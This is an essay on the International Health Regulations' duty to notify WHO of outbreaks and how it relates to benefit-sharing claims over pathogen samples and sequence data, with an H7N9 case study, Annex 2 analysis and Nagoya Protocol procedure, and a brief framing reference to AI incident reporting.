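# The duty to report outbreaks and the bargain over pathogen samples, with the parallel for AI incidents

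## What a state reports and what it hands over

International health law obliges a state to warn the World Health Organization (WHO) when an outbreak on its territory may endanger other countries. The law promises nothing in return for this warning, which is called a notification. Samples of the same pathogen come under separate rules, known as access and benefit-sharing, which let a country set terms for access to its biological resources and claim a share of what others make from them. Governments have argued since the mid-2000s over how far the warning and the samples should depend on each other. A similar choice arises with artificial intelligence. A company may owe an authority a report that its AI system caused serious harm. Any right for the authority to test the model, read the logs of what it did, or hold a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can be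 part of the same obligation or a separate one.

### One outbreak, act by act

On 21 February 2013 the Fifth People's Hospital of Shanghai admitted a patient with an unknown disease. Five days later, at ten past one in the morning, an emergency doctor reported that this patient and a later one were father and son, and that the illness might be passing between them. By half past two the hospital had telephoned the local disease-control centre, and by half past ten the centre had ruled out the usual causes, from seasonal flu to Legionella. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses Between Novel Coronavirus Disease 2019*, date the first identification of a new bird flu virus to 22 March, more than three weeks later, and its isolation by China's national laboratory to 29 March. Nobody had previously reported the virus, H7N9, in a human.

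China notified WHO on 31 March, according to *Emergence of Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Causing Severe Human Illness* (2013), an American account of the first weeks. On 14 April, the radio station KWIT (2013) reported that Chinese scientists had posted the virus's genome two weeks earlier, at about the time of the notification. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2013) did not receive its first isolate, a virus grown from a patient's sample, until 11 April.

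Because of the warning, doctors abroad knew to look for the virus. On 5 April, five days after the notification, American authorities asked state health departments to watch for the infection in sick travellers returning from China. By 29 April, 18 states had reported 37 such travellers, none of whom had H7N9. Existing flu tests could flag the virus only as an influenza A whose subtype they could not identify, which is of limited use to a laboratory with no reason to be suspicious.

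Sequence data, the pathogen's genetic code as text, let laboratories start work on a virus they did not have. CDC used the posted genomes to build a test specific to the virus before any virus arrived. Richard Webby, a flu researcher in Memphis, used the same genomes to begin making a vaccine seed strain, the starting stock for production.

The isolate in the vial let CDC confirm that its test detected H7N9 and did not react to other things. CDC also grew the virus in hundreds of eggs, sent it to five laboratories, infected animals to study how it spread, and tried antiviral drugs on it. The drug work shows why a genome is an imperfect substitute for a live virus. One posted sequence contained a known marker of resistance to the main family of flu drugs, but it was unclear what the marker meant for patients. Laboratories tested a different isolate, a live virus from Anhui province, and found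 that those drugs worked against it.

Tests are released with less checking when their developers can't get physical samples or the pathogens isolated from them. Health Policy Watch quoted a speaker, Van Vooren, whose interviewees had trouble getting Zika samples from Brazil and so could not try their tests against the local strain. Van Vooren added that scientists look for ways around such obstacles and often wait for an infected traveller to bring the pathogen to them. A state therefore has less control over who can get the pathogen as the disease spreads.

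### WHO, emergencies and sovereign rights

WHO is the United Nations health agency. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) counts 193 member states since the United States declared its withdrawal complete in January 2026. The agency sets standards, advises governments and coordinates the response to emergencies, but it has little money of its own and cannot force a government to report an outbreak. The duty to notify comes from its International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules from 2005 that members amended in 2024.

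WHO's Director-General can go further and declare a public health emergency of international concern, an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes a current emergency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the outbreak had reached 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November 2026. The Director-General kept the emergency in force the next day. A declaration triggers recommendations to governments, but *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) points out that it brings WHO no new money or enforcement powers. A state has to notify WHO much earlier, when an event *may* amount to such an emergency, and most notified events, including H7N9, never do.

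Sovereign rights over biological resources come from environmental law. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity confirmed that a country may require its consent, on agreed terms, before anyone takes genetic resources from its territory. The obvious cases are plants and soil microbes with commercial uses. Many governments, including the European Union's, hold that the same principle covers a virus from a patient's lungs, while the pharmaceutical industry has argued that pathogens do not belong under it. *What Are the Options?* (Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2022) lists what a providing country might ask for: credit and co-authorship, fees or royalties, vaccines and drugs during the outbreak, or help in building its own laboratories. It also notes that the IHR require "public health information" and do not explicitly require samples or sequence data, although the United States once argued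 that they cover samples too.

Sequence data do not fit well under either body of law. ASIL's *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security*, written around 2021 by Gian Luca Burci and Frederic Perron-Welch, describes a legal vacuum that privately run databases had filled. Anyone can download a genome, and a skilled laboratory can use synthetic biology to rebuild part or all of the pathogen from it. A country that publishes a genome has therefore given away some of the value of its samples, possibly before anyone has agreed to pay for them.

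### Three intervals

To tell whether a dispute over samples slows warnings, researchers have to time warnings and sample sharing separately. They can measure the time from detection to each of three events: notification, publication of sequence data, and the first delivery of material to a laboratory abroad. Detection is the day someone in the country's health system first records the event as unusual.

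In an invented country, a hospital flags three unusual cases of pneumonia on 3 March. The government notifies WHO on 10 March, its scientists publish a genome on 14 March, and a foreign laboratory receives a vial of the pathogen on 12 April. These steps come 7, 11 and 40 days after the hospital's alert. If the government instead wants a promise of vaccines before it ships anything, the vial might not arrive until 2 June. The government could still send the warning and publish the genome on the original dates, or it could delay both, to 13 April and 17 April.

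| Days from detection to | No dispute | Dispute delays samples only | Dispute, and a late warning | H7N9, China, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 7 | 7 | 41 | 33 |
| Published sequence data | 11 | 11 | 45 | about 33 |
| Delivery of material | 40 | 91 | 91 | 44 |

If only the samples are late, the world loses seven weeks of laboratory work on the live virus but no warning time. If the warning is late too, every other country also spends an extra 34 days unprepared. The dates alone do not show that the dispute caused this delay.

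The H7N9 column counts 33 days from the doctor's report of 26 February to China's notification of WHO. Shanghai's laboratories took 24 of those days to identify the virus, the national laboratory took seven more to confirm it, and China notified WHO two days after that. A long interval is therefore not by itself evidence of concealment, because it includes both the time a country needs to identify the pathogen and the time it spends deciding whether to report it. Only the time spent deciding could respond to a bargain over benefits. Where the records allow it, the date of laboratory identification should be listed beside the three intervals, and two outbreaks can be compared fairly only if both counts start from the same kind of event.

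Public health already has a standard of this sort, the 7-1-7 target. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as detecting an outbreak within seven days, notifying public health authorities within one more day, and beginning the response within another seven. Those authorities may be a district office rather than WHO, and the target sets no deadline for sharing a genome sequence or a physical sample.

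### From a benefit claim to a late warning

If a state claims benefits from its pathogens, the claim could delay its warning of an outbreak in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

Most crudely, a government could use its warning as leverage, withholding it until others meet its terms. This is hard to do, because the government has to hint that it has a warning to give, and the hint reveals much of what the warning would. Samples are better for bargaining, because others can know they exist and still need them. A government that wants good terms for its virus samples might even do best to announce the outbreak early, since nobody will bargain for a virus they haven't heard of. *Sovereignty, sanctions, and data sharing under international law* criticizes threats of sanctions for entrenching the idea of pathogens as "bargaining chips", a phrase it applies to samples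 and associated data, not to the warning. Leverage makes more sense as a threat to withhold warning of the next outbreak. If a government did use it on the current one, notification and delivery of samples would both stall, then both follow soon after a deal.

A state can also delay a warning unintentionally, if one legal procedure covers both the warning and the material. Suppose a statute requires a permit before any "pathogen information" leaves the country, and the same office handles permits for vials. A two-line message to WHO would then wait behind a contract. Permit systems can stall material. In the mpox case that Van Vooren described, a European biobank held a sample it could not share, and a national authority never answered the request for a permit. Finding out whether any state sends its warnings through such an office would require checking its statutes and practice. If one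 did, the delay would recur in outbreak after outbreak, including those where nobody was disputing the samples.

The remaining possibility is that a dispute over samples could make a country less willing to report outbreaks in general. Officials who believe that foreign firms profited from their country's viruses may be slower to answer WHO's next query, even about an unrelated disease. Lencucha and Bandara cite Indonesia's dispute over flu samples, which began in 2006, as an example of mistrust between states that are supposed to share information. Because that dispute was about samples, its effect on warnings is an inference, and accepting it would require evidence that Indonesia later became slower to report other diseases.

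Separation means keeping the duty to warn legally independent of any agreement about material, data or benefits. It would remove any procedure the two share. It would do less to stop a government from using a warning as leverage, though a government that withheld one could no longer cite an unfinished contract as its legal excuse. Separation offers no obvious cure for resentment and might make it worse, because the state would have to warn first and hope for something in return later.

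### The cost of speaking up

A simpler, competing explanation is that states delay because they lose trade and travel when they report. Lencucha and Bandara report that hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests during the 2003 SARS epidemic. Kenya lost visitors because of the West African Ebola outbreak, although it was far from any case. Such fears are older than benefit claims. The international rules of 1951, which came four decades before the biodiversity convention, already required governments to report cholera, yellow fever and plague within 24 hours. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* records that governments often failed to comply because they feared an overreaction against their travel and trade.

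Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, puts the calculation into a formal model. Other countries respond to a known outbreak with help, *m*, and with border bans, *b*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A state that successfully hides a severe outbreak suffers its full damage, which the model sets at 1. A state that reports suffers 1 − *m* from the disease and *b* from the bans, so reporting pays when *m* is larger than *b*. Once other governments are sure that the outbreak is severe, their best choices are

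*m* = (1 + α)/γ and *b* = (1 − α)/λ,

where α, also between 0 and 1, measures how closely the state is integrated with them, and γ and λ measure how costly help and bans are to provide. Closer integration brings more help and fewer bans. Setting the two equal gives a threshold of α = (γ − λ)/(γ + λ). If help costs three times as much as bans, a state with α below one half does better to keep quiet, provided it expects WHO to keep quiet too.

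Ge then tests a prediction about the 2005 reform, which let WHO publicise an outbreak without the state's consent and so made silence riskier for states isolated from the United States and its allies. Reports from those states did rise afterwards. Ge counts the outbreak notices WHO published, which is better evidence of whether states report than of how quickly they do. *Concealing Disease* analysed the timeliness of reports from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness, as well as inability, delayed them.

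Inability still explains much of the failure to report. Talwar and colleagues surveyed a small, self-selected sample of 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 Asia-Pacific countries and territories, and half of them rated lack of staff as a high-impact barrier to reporting. Interviews with 16 of them also revealed worries about economic damage and reputation. Talwar and colleagues note that the usual explanations for a state's failure to report are that it lacks the means or expects reporting to do it too much harm, and neither explanation depends on a claim to benefits.

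The model also provides an argument against separating benefits from warnings. There, help makes reporting worthwhile, and *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* likewise weighs the medical assistance and vaccines that a report can bring against the restrictions it can provoke. If a warning reliably brought vaccines, states might warn sooner, and a law that kept benefits strictly apart from warnings would remove that incentive.

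Fear of lost trade and limited laboratories also delay warnings, so the cases have to show whether governments that were claiming benefits from a pathogen warned even later than those causes would explain. They also have to show whether legally separating the duty to warn from the claim to benefits made a difference.

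## The duty to notify under the International Health Regulations

Until 2007, international law required governments to report only a short list of diseases. The rules covered six diseases in 1969, but by 1981 amendments had left only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a news release from the Pan American Health Organization. WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, called for a wider version in 1995. Governments had still not agreed on one when SARS, a respiratory disease new to science, spread across borders in 2003. The rules then in force did not require anyone to report SARS because it was not on the list.

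The 2005 revision replaced the list with a test that any kind of event can meet. It also tried to address governments' failure to report outbreaks. According to WHO's *Report of the Review Committee regarding amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2023), by an expert committee that advises the organisation, the revision let WHO declare an international emergency, issue non-binding recommendations and use unofficial sources of information. Because WHO can use those sources, a government that hides an outbreak can no longer assume that WHO is unaware of it. The revision relied on this risk of exposure and did not fine governments for staying silent or pay them for reporting.

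### Four questions and a clock

Each state names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the state's urgent messages. Before notifying WHO, the state assesses the event with a flow chart in Annex 2. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the chart and the full amended treaty.

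Four diseases skip the assessment questions altogether. A state must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype, which is why H7N9 was notifiable as soon as China had identified it. For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several others, and for any event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials have to answer four questions:

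- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify.

Suppose again that a hospital flags three unusual cases of pneumonia on 3 March, and that the health ministry hears of them on 7 March. One of the patients is a nurse who treated the other two, and the national laboratory cannot identify the cause. The impact is serious even with only three cases, because Annex 2 gives cases among health staff as an example of high impact. It also counts an event as serious if the country needs outside help to investigate it. The unknown agent makes the event unusual as well, so the ministry has the two yes answers it needs. It would probably get a third, on the risk of international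 spread, because the first patient returned from a trade fair abroad two weeks earlier. The answer on restrictions is no for now, because nobody has yet suspected a food export or restricted travel over a similar illness.

Governments that hide outbreaks usually do so because they fear trade and travel bans, but that last question makes the likelihood of bans a reason to report. Even a request for information from foreign officials or the international press can count towards a yes. Under the question on seriousness, a shortage of vaccines, drugs or laboratory staff is also a reason to notify, and nothing in the chart lets a government wait until someone has promised to supply them.

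The words "serious" and "significant" leave room for judgement, however, and the worked examples in Annex 2 are not binding. A ministry reluctant to report a milder cluster than this one could answer no to three of the questions without obviously acting in bad faith.

The time limits also leave room for delay. Article 6 gives a state 24 hours to notify, counted from its assessment of the event, not from the hospital's alert. Annex 1, which lists the capacities every state must build, requires the ability to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. It also requires local staff to pass essential information up "immediately", but gives no number of hours for that stage. In the example, the ministry could finish its assessment on 9 March and notify on 10 March, a week after the hospital raised the alarm, and still meet both limits.

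| Step | Who acts | Time limit in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an urgent report | The state | Must have the capacity to do it within 48 hours |
| Notify WHO | The state | 24 hours from the assessment |
| Send further information | The state | "Timely" |
| Report an imported or exported case found elsewhere | Another state | 24 hours from the evidence, as far as practicable |
| Answer WHO's request for verification | The state | 24 hours for a first reply and for available information |
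| Publish sequence data or ship material | The state | None |

WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) records that India, the United States, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia all proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to Article 6. The review committee thought this would repeat Annex 1 but make a crucial obligation clearer. Governments left the limit out of the text they adopted in 2024. A state that takes three weeks to assess an outbreak has therefore arguably failed to maintain the capacity that Annex 1 requires, but its 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO does not start until it finishes the assessment.

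### After the warning, and without one

After notifying WHO of an event, a state must continue to send it "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information available to it" under Article 6(2). Where possible, this includes case definitions, laboratory results, the source of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the control measures in use. The state must also report the difficulties it faces and the support it needs. It can ask for help in the same message as the warning, but must report regardless of the response to that request.

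If a state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may constitute an international emergency, Article 7 requires it to provide "all relevant public health information", whatever the event's origin or source. The duty therefore applies equally to a natural outbreak and a laboratory accident.

An event that falls short of the Annex 2 threshold comes under Article 8, which until 2025 said that a state *may* keep WHO advised and now says that it *should*. Japan had asked for a duty to consult within 72 hours whenever a state lacked the information to complete the assessment. The WHO committee advised against compulsory consultation. It feared that governments would then tell WHO about fewer events, because they valued being able to consult without admitting that anything was notifiable. The same concern applies to any law that tries to collect early warnings, since people may stop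 talking informally if doing so carries legal consequences.

Article 9 lets WHO consider reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as the press, doctors or other states. A state that finds an imported case must tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, so an infected traveller can reveal an outbreak that the country of origin has not reported. WHO must ask the government concerned about such a report before acting on it. Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to acknowledge the request and 24 hours to supply what public health information it has.

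WHO also offers to help assess the event. If the government declines, and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this rule. The United States had wanted a much stricter rule, under which 48 hours without an acceptance would count as a refusal and WHO would have to share the information immediately. The committee objected that short deadlines were unrealistic for governments that need several offices to approve a reply, and that making the article punitive could damage cooperation.

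States that report get some protection through confidentiality. Article 11 requires WHO to send other governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But WHO may not make a state's notification generally available to them until the Director-General has declared an emergency, WHO has confirmed international spread, control measures look likely to fail, the state cannot carry them out, or the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls. WHO must consult the state first. It may then also inform the public if information about the event is already circulating and people need an authoritative account.

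These provisions partly reduce the harm a government risks by reporting an outbreak. It can report to WHO in confidence, but only until the disease crosses a border.

### No payment for reporting and no penalty for silence

Articles 6 to 10 do not make a state's duty to report depend on money, medicines or a promise about the use of its samples. Other articles deal with help. WHO assists states that ask for it, and under Article 44 states undertake to collaborate "to the extent possible", including in raising money for developing countries. The treaty gives a government no right to stop notifying if that help never comes.

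The Regulations also set no penalty for a government that fails to notify. Under Article 56, states in a dispute are to negotiate, and they may agree to refer the matter to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only for a state that has accepted it in writing. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the Health Assembly, where governments judge one another. In 2024 governments added a committee to support implementation, and Article 54 bis describes its work as "non-adversarial, non-punitive".

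Experts have long criticised the regulations for lacking enforceable sanctions. *Sovereignty, sanctions, and data sharing under international law*, by Rourke, Eccleston-Turner and Switzer, recounts that a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic called this the "most important structural shortcoming" of the regulations, and that a later panel on Ebola asked for options. In 2021 Germany's health minister pointed to the World Trade Organization as a model. The article argues that the organization only authorises a member that has won a dispute to retaliate itself, which small economies can rarely afford to do. A similar system in health would expose the poorest countries to sanctions that they could not impose on others.

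A state can end up worse off by reporting an outbreak than by staying silent. Governments that report quickly sometimes face unjustified travel and trade restrictions, which Article 43 limits but does not forbid, and the WHO committee called the treaty's incentives "misaligned" for this reason. The committee wanted to reward openness, but it did not propose to make warnings conditional on rewards. It wrote of scientific data and the benefits derived from them that "one of these essential values should not be traded for the other".

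### Whether a genome is public health information

The treaty does not define "public health information". If the phrase includes sequence data, a state that has sequenced a new virus must already share the genome with WHO, whatever its position on benefit-sharing. If it also includes biological material, the state must share the virus itself, and giving warnings and sharing samples are no longer separate matters.

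The duty to notify arguably covers genetic sequence data. The list in Article 6 opens with "including", so it is not exhaustive, and one of its examples is "laboratory results", which would include a genome. Article 7 more broadly covers all relevant information, and a genome is plainly relevant to anyone trying to build a test. WHO (2016) took a similar position in a policy statement on emergencies, which called the sharing of sequence data "as important as the sharing of other event-related information in the IHR". The word "other" suggests that WHO already counted sequences as such information. But that wording does not make sharing compulsory, and a policy statement cannot add to what governments agreed in a treaty.

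The argument against is that the text lists case counts, deaths and control measures but never mentions genomes. Rourke and her co-authors accept that some people read sequence data into the phrase, but note that the regulations do not specify it. The WHO compilation also shows the United States and New Zealand asking to insert "genetic sequence data" into Article 6, with similar wording from the European Union, Russia and Indonesia. They would have had less reason to ask if everyone had agreed that the duty already existed. Malaysia wanted the sharing of sequences to depend on each state's capacity and national law.

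The African Group proposed the reverse. Its paragraph said that the regulations do not require states to share sequence data, and that states would consider sharing it only once a benefit-sharing system was working and delivering fair benefits. This is the clearest attempt in the negotiations to make anything in Article 6 conditional on benefits, but it applied only to genetic data. The African governments did not ask for that condition on the warning or the case counts that follow it.

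The review committee found a requirement to share sequences "generally appropriate" and preferred the wording "genetic sequence data if available". It also noted a practical difficulty, which is that most sequences are shared through public databases that WHO does not run, often by scientists who do not act for their government. Governments adopted neither the proposal to expressly include sequence data nor the proposal to expressly exclude it, and the list in Article 6 is the same as it was in 2005. Their failure to agree does not settle whether the 2005 wording covers sequence data.

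On balance, the text gives a reasonable basis for arguing that a government must share a genome it already holds, but a poor one for arguing that it must sequence a virus, because the duty covers only information "available to it". Even on a broad reading, the government would have to share the genome only with WHO, which could pass it to other governments only within the limits of Article 11. Vaccine companies could not demand the genome, and the government would not have to post it in a database. A broad reading would therefore do less to shorten the time between detection and the publication of sequence data than its supporters might hope.

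The case for including physical material is much weaker, because a virus is distinct from information about it. Negri and Eccleston-Turner (2022), in *One Health and Pathogen Sharing*, conclude that the regulations provide no basis for sharing pathogens, and Rourke and her co-authors think samples are clearly outside them. The treaty's wording supports this reading. Annex 1 refers to "samples" when it describes laboratory work, and Article 46 refers to "biological substances" and "diagnostic specimens", but the articles on notification use none of these terms.

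The European Union proposed an addition to Article 7 that would have obliged a state to make microbial material and samples available to WHO within a fixed number of hours, which the proposal left blank. The WHO committee considered an hourly deadline impractical and warned that receiving samples might raise problems with WHO's mandate, capabilities and liabilities. It added that the drafters would have to address benefit-sharing under the Nagoya Protocol, the 2010 treaty on access to genetic resources. The committee's wording was not wholly consistent, and one passage referred to "information, including pathogen samples". Governments did not adopt the proposal. Rizk and colleagues describe the sharing of pathogens as standard practice among states, done in a spirit of collaboration and without an explicit duty.

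Article 46 is the closest the treaty comes to a duty to share pathogen samples. States must "facilitate the transport, entry, exit, processing and disposal" of specimens and reagents for verification and public health response. This helps a laboratory that already has permission to send a sample get it through customs, but it does not oblige anyone to send one. The duty is also "subject to national law", so a state can enforce statutes that require a permit or a benefit-sharing contract before export. A company developing a commercial vaccine might also struggle to show that its work counts as verification or public health response.

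Under Article 57, the regulations do not affect rights and obligations under other international agreements, and states should interpret the regulations and those agreements so that they are compatible. A providing country can therefore also argue that it gave up none of its rights under the biodiversity treaties by notifying an outbreak. It cannot use Article 57 to justify withholding the notification, because the biodiversity treaties govern access to genetic resources, and reporting that three people have pneumonia does not provide such access.

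### Money and medicines in the 2024 amendments

In 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments proposed more than 300 amendments to the Regulations in sixteen submissions, some made on behalf of whole regions. The Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and they then had ten months to reject the changes or enter reservations. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. Four states that had rejected an earlier procedural reform had until March 2026 to object, and for them the amendments take effect on 19 September 2026. The United States was among the governments that rejected the 2024 amendments, in July 2025, so its obligations depend on the older text.

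The duty to warn changed little. Annex 2 now lists clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that states must assess using its questions. This would include the three pneumonia patients in the example. States must also designate a national authority to coordinate implementation. The Director-General can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alarm for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

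The larger additions concern fairness. The treaty's principles now include promoting "equity and solidarity". Article 13 requires WHO to work to remove barriers to "timely and equitable access" to vaccines, drugs, tests and other health products. WHO must assess needs, support wider production, and share a manufacturer's technical file with a state that requests it, if the manufacturer agrees. A new Coordinating Financial Mechanism under Article 44 bis is meant to find and mobilise money to help states, particularly developing ones, build their capacities.

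For the first time, then, the duty to notify and an undertaking about medicines stand in the same treaty. Three features of the text show that neither is a condition of the other:

- The notification articles contain no reference to Article 13 or to the financial mechanism, and the amendments gave states no new ground for withholding a report.
- WHO's work on access begins when the Director-General declares an emergency. A state that promptly reports an outbreak which never becomes one, as most never do, gains nothing from this provision.
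- WHO is to work on access according to public health risks and needs. A government that concealed an outbreak for a month would not forfeit its claim to vaccines.

The commitments are also too weak to compensate a state for reporting an outbreak, because they do not guarantee it any doses. States undertake to assist one another "subject to applicable law and available resources", and the financial mechanism is to "promote" funding and "work to mobilize" it.

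Reporting and help are still connected in practice, because the Director-General relies partly on information from the affected state when deciding whether to declare an emergency. A late warning can delay the declaration and any help it brings. That gives a government some reason to report early, at least when it expects the outbreak to become an emergency. This is a weak version of the incentive in Ge's model, where a government benefits from reporting if the expected help outweighs the bans. The amendments make help slightly more likely, but they do not make the duty to warn depend on it.

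### How fast states report

The WHO committee wrote that states had frequently delayed their notifications, including during COVID-19, but it did not quantify the delays. Researchers outside WHO have trouble measuring them because Article 11 keeps many notifications confidential. They mostly work from the outbreaks that WHO has chosen to publish.

Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, analysed all the outbreak notices that WHO published from 1996 to 2009. They estimated when each outbreak started, then measured how long people took to discover it and to report it publicly. Both intervals shortened over the period, with the rate of discovery rising by about 7 percent a year and the rate of public reporting by about 6 percent. Among individual regions, only the Western Pacific showed a statistically significant improvement in discovery,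 and only the Eastern Mediterranean showed one in public reporting.

The faster reporting is hard to attribute to the 2005 regulations, which came into force in June 2007, when most of the study period was over. Internet news, email networks of doctors and better laboratory tests were spreading in the same years. Almost every country became bound by the new rules at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group. The study also counts public reports, which can come from a newspaper as well as a ministry, so faster reports need not mean that governments were more willing to report. An outbreak that a state successfully concealed would not appear in the data.

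The 7-1-7 target helps show where delays occur by setting separate limits of seven days from a public health threat's emergence to its detection, one day from detection to notifying a public health authority, and seven more days to complete the early response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Of these, 22 met the detection target, 29 met the notification target and 20 met the response target. Only 11 met all three.

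Notification was the step these countries most often completed on time, although 12 of the 41 events still missed the one-day limit. The finding does not apply directly to Article 6, because a district officer who promptly telephones the capital does not control what a minister later tells WHO. The five countries may also be more committed to reporting than others, since they took part in a study of their own performance. Still, the numbers support the view that many warnings are late because outbreaks are detected late, a problem that no rule about benefits would fix.

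None of these figures isolates the effect of a claim to samples on reporting. The researchers did not record whether a government was seeking benefits from the pathogen when it reported, or whether the same office handled both outbreak reports and export permits. *Concealing Disease* attributed part of the delay to unwillingness, but a government may be just as unwilling to report because it wants to protect tourism as because it wants to control its samples. A better study would compare one country's reporting before and after it began withholding samples, and include diseases over which it had no dispute.

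## Benefit-sharing law applied to pathogens

A government that wants something in return for a virus has to rely on environmental law, because the health regulations don't entitle it to anything. Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 to conserve living things, use them sustainably, and share fairly what people gain from their genetic resources. Under Article 15, which Lajaunie and Morand (2020) quote in *Nagoya Protocol and Infectious Diseases*, governments control access to their genetic resources but should also make access easier for environmentally sound uses.

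The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty adopted in 2010 and in force since 12 October 2014, turned this principle into a procedure. *The Nagoya Protocol on access and benefit sharing* (Beato and Veneroso, 2023) explains that a user of a genetic resource may need prior informed consent, which is the express permission of the providing country's government, and mutually agreed terms, a binding contract with that country on how the user will share the benefits. The Protocol sets no price and no fixed deadline. Each country writes its own statute and decides which resources it covers, and a country without such a law imposes no requirements on foreign users.

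The Protocol also requires countries to check that researchers and companies working there obtained their material legally, so a laboratory in Germany cannot ignore a missing Kenyan permit because it got the virus from a colleague in France. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Lajaunie and Morand call it "legal nonsense" to conclude that Americans are exempt. Americans must still follow the law of the country that provides the sample.

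### How a virus comes to count as a genetic resource

The treaties define a genetic resource as genetic material of actual or potential value, from a plant, an animal, a microbe or another source. A flu virus in a throat swab fits this definition because it carries genes and somebody might make a vaccine from it. The Protocol excludes human genetic resources, so it doesn't cover the patient's DNA in the same swab. A laboratory "utilises" the virus when it conducts research and development on the virus's genetic or biochemical composition, which includes most of the work on a new test or vaccine.

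It is less obvious that a conservation treaty *should* cover viruses, since the Protocol directs shared benefits towards conserving biodiversity and viruses such as bird flu are not something people want to conserve. According to Beato and Veneroso, negotiators took up the question only in the final phases, after Indonesia had refused to send its H5N1 samples to WHO. Developed countries tried to exclude pathogens, or at least some uses of them, and developing countries insisted on including them.

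The Protocol's loose definition of research could also delay outbreak warnings. The European Commission treats identifying an organism, including by sequencing its DNA, as a step that comes before utilisation, so a diagnosis needs no benefit-sharing contract. Beato and Veneroso cite Malawi and India as countries that may treat sequencing as research and attach benefit-sharing obligations to it. They point out that veterinary laboratories have to sequence some animal pathogens to find out whether the disease is notifiable. Many countries send such specimens to a reference laboratory abroad. If a benefit-sharing permit for the shipment takes six weeks, the diagnosis and any warning based on it will be at least six weeks late, even if nobody is bargaining over the sample.

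For human disease, states can avoid this problem because the International Health Regulations allow, and sometimes require, them to report an event whose cause is unknown. But a ministry that preferred to wait for a laboratory result could still justify the delay. Beato and Veneroso describe the danger as a risk created by the law and do not document an outbreak in which it delayed a report.

### What Article 8(b) requires in an emergency

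The compromise between the two camps became Article 8(b). Parties to the Protocol must "pay due regard to cases of present or imminent emergencies" that threaten human, animal or plant health. They *may* also consider the need for fast access to genetic resources and fast sharing of the benefits, including affordable treatments for people who need them.

Only the first of these sentences is binding, and it requires very little. A government could consider the emergency, keep its ordinary permit procedure and still claim to have complied. The article does not suspend the need for consent, set a time limit or oblige anyone to release a sample. It also mentions fast benefits alongside fast access, so a government can reasonably reply that a company seeking quick access to the virus should be as quick to promise treatments.

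The emergency exception also leaves countries to decide what counts as an emergency. Three unexplained cases of pneumonia may not look like one, although a foreign laboratory could learn most from a sample taken that early. The exception does not cover routine flu surveillance, which is not an emergency.

Few countries have made much use of the article. *The Nagoya protocol and research on emerging infectious diseases* (Knauf, Abel and Hallmaier-Wacker, 2019) cites the Convention secretariat's analysis of national reports, in which 42 of 75 parties said they paid attention to health emergencies. Only a minority saw a need for exceptions or a faster procedure for pathogens, and very few of those had published either.

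### Getting a sample under a permit law

Suppose that the invented country from the earlier examples has notified WHO of its three pneumonia cases and published a genome. A laboratory abroad has built a test from the genome and wants the virus itself, to check that the test works. The country has a typical access law. The laboratory would have to:

1. **Find out whether the law applies.** Its staff look for a statute and check whether it covers pathogens, and whether checking a diagnostic test counts as research. If the text is unclear, they have to ask, and the official who answers may be unsure as well.
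2. **Apply for consent.** The environment ministry may handle the application even though the health ministry holds the vial. Lajaunie and Morand describe successive national, provincial and local decisions, each of which can require its own permit.
3. **Negotiate the terms.** The two sides have to agree on payment, credit and whether the laboratory may pass the virus to a company. Neither of them knows yet whether the virus will be worth anything.
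4. **Arrange the shipment.** Dangerous pathogens need special packaging, a willing carrier and customs clearance. This is the one stage at which the health regulations help, because they tell states to facilitate transport.
5. **Keep the paperwork with the virus.** A manufacturer that later receives the virus has to confirm that the original consent covers its own use.

Obtaining consent and agreeing on terms takes up most of the time, from several weeks to months according to Knauf and colleagues. Their article is a short opinion piece based on their experience as microbiologists, so it gives a plausible range but no average. The burden grows as an outbreak spreads to more countries. A consortium that wants to check its test against strains from twelve countries may have to go through the procedure twelve times, and it can't begin the full comparison until the slowest office has finished.

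The country had sent its warning before the laboratory applied for a permit. Publishing the genome would have needed one only if the national law extended to sequence data. Governments disagree about whether the Protocol itself covers such data. Katee and Tiambo (2021) write in *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* that the United States, the European Union and Japan have consistently argued that it covers only physical material, while Brazil, Ethiopia, India and Malaysia have argued that it also covers information from that material.

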